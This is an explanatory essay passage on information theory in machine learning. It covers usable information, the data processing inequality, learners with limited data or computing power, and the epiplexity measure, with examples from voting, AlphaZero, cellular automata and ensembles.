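The three voters who are each right 70% of the time make a simple test case. Suppose one reader can see only one vote and another can see all three. The table gives the usable information about the right answer, in bits.

| What the reader receives | Reader who sees one vote | Reader who sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| The three votes | 0.119 | 0.305 |
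| Their majority | 0.247 | 0.247 |

Replacing the three votes with their majority more than doubles the usable information for the reader who sees one vote, but loses 0.058 bits for the other reader, consistent with the data processing inequality.

However, very few readers are as limited as the first one. A reader can extract all 0.305 bits by adding up the votes, because each vote multiplies the odds on its answer by 0.7/0.3, whatever the other votes are. This example therefore limits what the reader can see much more than it limits computing power.

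Processing the data helps a learner more when the learner can't combine inputs. In the example where AdaBoost couldn't start, an email is spam if it contains exactly one of the words "invoice" and "refund". A learner whose predictors each check a single word gets zero bits of information about whether an email is spam. If someone adds a column that records whether exactly one of the words is present, that learner gets the full bit, and AdaBoost can solve the problem.

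### When examples are scarce

A learner may also predict poorly because it has seen too few examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures information by how much an input improves the predictions of a learner that has prior beliefs and updates them on a finite dataset.

This quantity can be negative. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, but a learner that has seen no data believes they match two times out of three. Without seeing Y, it gives each result of X a probability of 50%, for a log loss of one bit. After seeing Y, its loss is 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 when they don't, or 1.085 on average, so the quantity is −0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that with enough data their measure approaches ordinary mutual information, as long as the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers.

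Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study accuracy directly. They prove that processing the input cannot make an ideal classifier more accurate, where an ideal classifier is one that uses the exact probability of each answer for every input. They then consider a classifier that has to learn from examples.

In their model, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The numbers scatter randomly around a centre, which differs between the classes. The classifier averages its training examples from each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. With N examples per class, its error rate is approximately

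Q(√S / √[1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)])

Here Q(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds x, and S measures how far apart the classes are compared with the random scatter.

The processing reduces the d numbers to a smaller number, k, of combinations that keep the whole difference between the centres. Replacing d with k in the formula makes the denominator smaller, which lowers the error rate for every finite N. The advantage shrinks to zero as N grows, because the terms containing d do too. The table applies the formula to one of the paper's settings, with S at 0.5625, d at 2,000 and k at 1,000.

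| Training examples in total | Error rate, original inputs | Error rate, processed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.3% | 32.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 100,000 | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Unlimited | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The processing helps because each estimated average is slightly wrong in all 2,000 directions, and only one direction distinguishes the classes. Discarding half of the other directions removes half of that error, but it wouldn't help an ideal classifier, which already ignores those directions.

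Turgeman and Tirer prove that a helpful reduction always exists in this model, but someone still has to find the direction that matters. They show how to learn it from unlabeled examples, which are additional data. In one of their image experiments, the program that removed noise from photographs had also trained on additional data, 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw. Cleaning the photographs lowered the classifier's error rate, and the relative improvement rose and then fell as the number of labeled photographs grew. They report similar results with a noise remover trained without clean images.

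### Epiplexity

Usable information always concerns a particular question, such as whether the order was to attack. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a learner can get out of a dataset without first choosing a question. Their measure, *epiplexity*, distinguishes between the structure that a time-limited observer can learn and the part of the data that looks random to that observer.

The idea is to find the shortest description of the data. A description has two parts, a program P that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and the extra bits needed to identify the actual dataset X once P is known. Only programs that finish within a time limit T are allowed. Let |P| be the length of the program in bits, and let P* be the program that minimises

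|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random.

Suppose X is 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats the coin as fair needs 1,000 bits to identify the tosses. Stating the 90% might make the program 10 bits longer, but it reduces the bits needed to identify the tosses to 469. The program, including those 10 bits, is the structure in X, and the 469 bits are noise. With only ten tosses, stating the 90% would save about 5 bits and add 10, so the best program would leave it out. Larger datasets usually have more epiplexity because more of their patterns are worth describing.

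The time limit matters for data such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and an observer with unlimited time could look for the seed by trying every possibility. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, its output has almost the maximum entropy for an observer with realistic time limits, in this case nearly a million bits. The output's epiplexity stays close to that of a trivial program, so the generator creates a great deal of apparent randomness but almost nothing for that observer to learn.

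Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information each network has absorbed in training. The simpler estimate adds up the difference between the loss on each new token and the final model's loss on it. Suppose a model reads four batches of a million tokens each, with average losses of 5, 3, 2.2 and 2 bits per token, and the final model's loss is 2 bits per token on all of them. The differences are 3, 1, 0.2 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate is 4.2 million bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

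This shortcut isn't rigorous. A more careful method has one network (the teacher) generate training text for another (the student), and counts the bits needed to tell the student which tokens the teacher drew, given the student's predictions. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the shortcut. The shortcut's estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

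### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became stronger than any person. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training method is also short. But the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and has learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions.

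The rules of the game determine the best move in every position, so in Shannon's terms, training provides zero bits about that move to someone who has the rules. The network also has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed can reproduce it. By either measure, the network can't have learned much, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues consider plainly wrong.

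They explain that a short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end and picking the best move, but it would take impossibly long to run. A player with limited time needs shortcuts, and describing many shortcuts takes more space than stating the rules. AlphaZero's training produced these shortcuts by computation.

In Li and colleagues' terms, the rules give self-play an outside signal, which explains why AlphaZero learned good moves instead of confirming its own habits. It doesn't explain how the network could contain more information than the rules, which take up only a few hundred bytes. Epiplexity offers an answer, but Finzi and colleagues argue for it from the sizes of the rules and the network and don't estimate AlphaZero's epiplexity. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for that estimate, since a large network can store much less information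 than its size suggests.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller experiment with *elementary cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, then measured the information in 100 million tokens of such results.

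| Rule | A cell's next value | What happened to the loss | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Didn't fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Fell slowly throughout | Medium | High |

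In all three cases the starting row determines the result, so the result's uncertainty by Shannon's measure is zero bits. The programs that generate the data are almost the same length and do the same amount of work. Yet rule 15 only moves the pattern sideways (after 48 steps the reversals cancel), rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide in partly predictable ways. Computation can create structure to learn, but most of it can also go into producing noise or nothing of interest.

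In another test, they applied rule 30 for only 4 steps to a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, or 32 when h is five. The model's loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h, and epiplexity also grew. The generating program only has to run the rule forwards, while the model has to work out which starting rows fit what it has seen so far. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

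More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. When the task was to predict rule 54 after 64 steps, models that predicted the final row directly gave the shortest descriptions at low compute budgets, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, models that wrote out every fourth row did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These models had probably learned the simple rule, and the larger budget let them run it. With enough computing power, the same would presumably happen in chess, where the short program would make AlphaZero's shortcuts unnecessary.

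### Structure is not the same as success

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure helps with a given task. For example, a model that learns rule 54 in detail does not become better at filtering spam.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the model has to infer how the game reached that position, and data in this order had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on the two orders did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

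Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the link more broadly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, such as scientific papers and computer code, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven other tasks. With only five points, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in twenty. Choosing training text for its epiplexity raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 43.3%, while an earlier selection method reached 42.8%.

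*PRECOCIAL* (2026) used synthetic data from small programs to prepare models for learning real text. Data with higher epiplexity generally led to better predictions afterwards (rank correlation 0.64). But epiplexity was a poor way to choose among similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, a program from an earlier round had higher epiplexity than the final program, even though the final program gave better results.

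*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to language models that write their own training problems. A model learns little from problems that are too easy, because they contain little it doesn't know, or from problems that are too hard, because they look like noise to it.

### In defence of the data processing inequality

None of these results shows that the theorem is false. Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the inequality, but the inequality is about mutual information, which is a different quantity. They agree that the inequality correctly limits how much a communication channel can carry, the problem Shannon was working on. Pimentel and Cotterell call it "theoretically sound", though unintuitive in practice.

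The old theorem even limits the new measure in many cases. Suppose V includes a predictor that gives each answer its true overall frequency, which is 50% for a fair yes/no question. H_V(Y) then equals the ordinary entropy H(Y). No predictor can have a lower average penalty than the ideal one, so H_V(Y|X) is at least H(Y|X), and subtracting gives

I_V(X → Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing can raise the left-hand side towards the limit but can't change the limit itself. Decryption raises the information the reader can use from about zero bits to one, but the encrypted message already contained that bit. Zenil and colleagues defend the theorem similarly, saying that it limits what any method can extract but doesn't help anyone choose a method.

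The blogger lydianottingham defends it differently, arguing that information enters through the choice of processing. In one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, subtracting the true average from the data makes the data more useful to a learner, but the learner doesn't know the true average, so whoever chose that step supplied it. This criticism of the example is fair, and it also applies to Turgeman and Tirer's reduction. A noise remover trained on thousands of other photographs also adds information from those photographs.

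The argument works less well for encryption. The post claims that someone trying every possible decryption needs to know the language to recognise the right one. But given enough time, a short, general program for finding prime factors can work out an RSA private key from the public key alone. The program contributes computation but contains no information about the enemy or the language.

### Pooling evidence or saving work

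We can see how much of an ensemble's gain depends on its learners' limited computing power by imagining a reader with unlimited computing power who receives the same inputs. If the extra predictors still help that reader, they provide separate evidence.

Even an ideal reader is right more often with three jurors' independent votes than with one. Such a reader also gains from combining guesses of an ox's weight, or many noisy labels on similar emails. Combining them takes only a little arithmetic, and the concepts of usable information and epiplexity aren't needed to explain the gain.

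A reader with unlimited computing power who already had the training images and labels would learn nothing more from ten networks trained on them that differ only in their random starting points. So the 5-point gain that Allen-Zhu and Li measured must come from making better use of the same data. Boosting also improves accuracy by making better use of a single dataset. The data processing inequality allows both gains but can't explain why a second network or rule helps, while an account of learners with limited computing power can.

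When a language model votes on its own answers, its weights already determine which answer it would give most often. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out that answer from the weights and would learn nothing from 64 attempts. For a learner with limited computing power, the attempts are a practical way to estimate the most common answer, and training on the result saves later users from repeating them.

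Models from different companies share much of their training data, but each may also have learned from text that the others never saw, which would give a panel of them some separate evidence. Nobody has measured how much of a panel's gain comes from this separate text and how much comes from the shared text.
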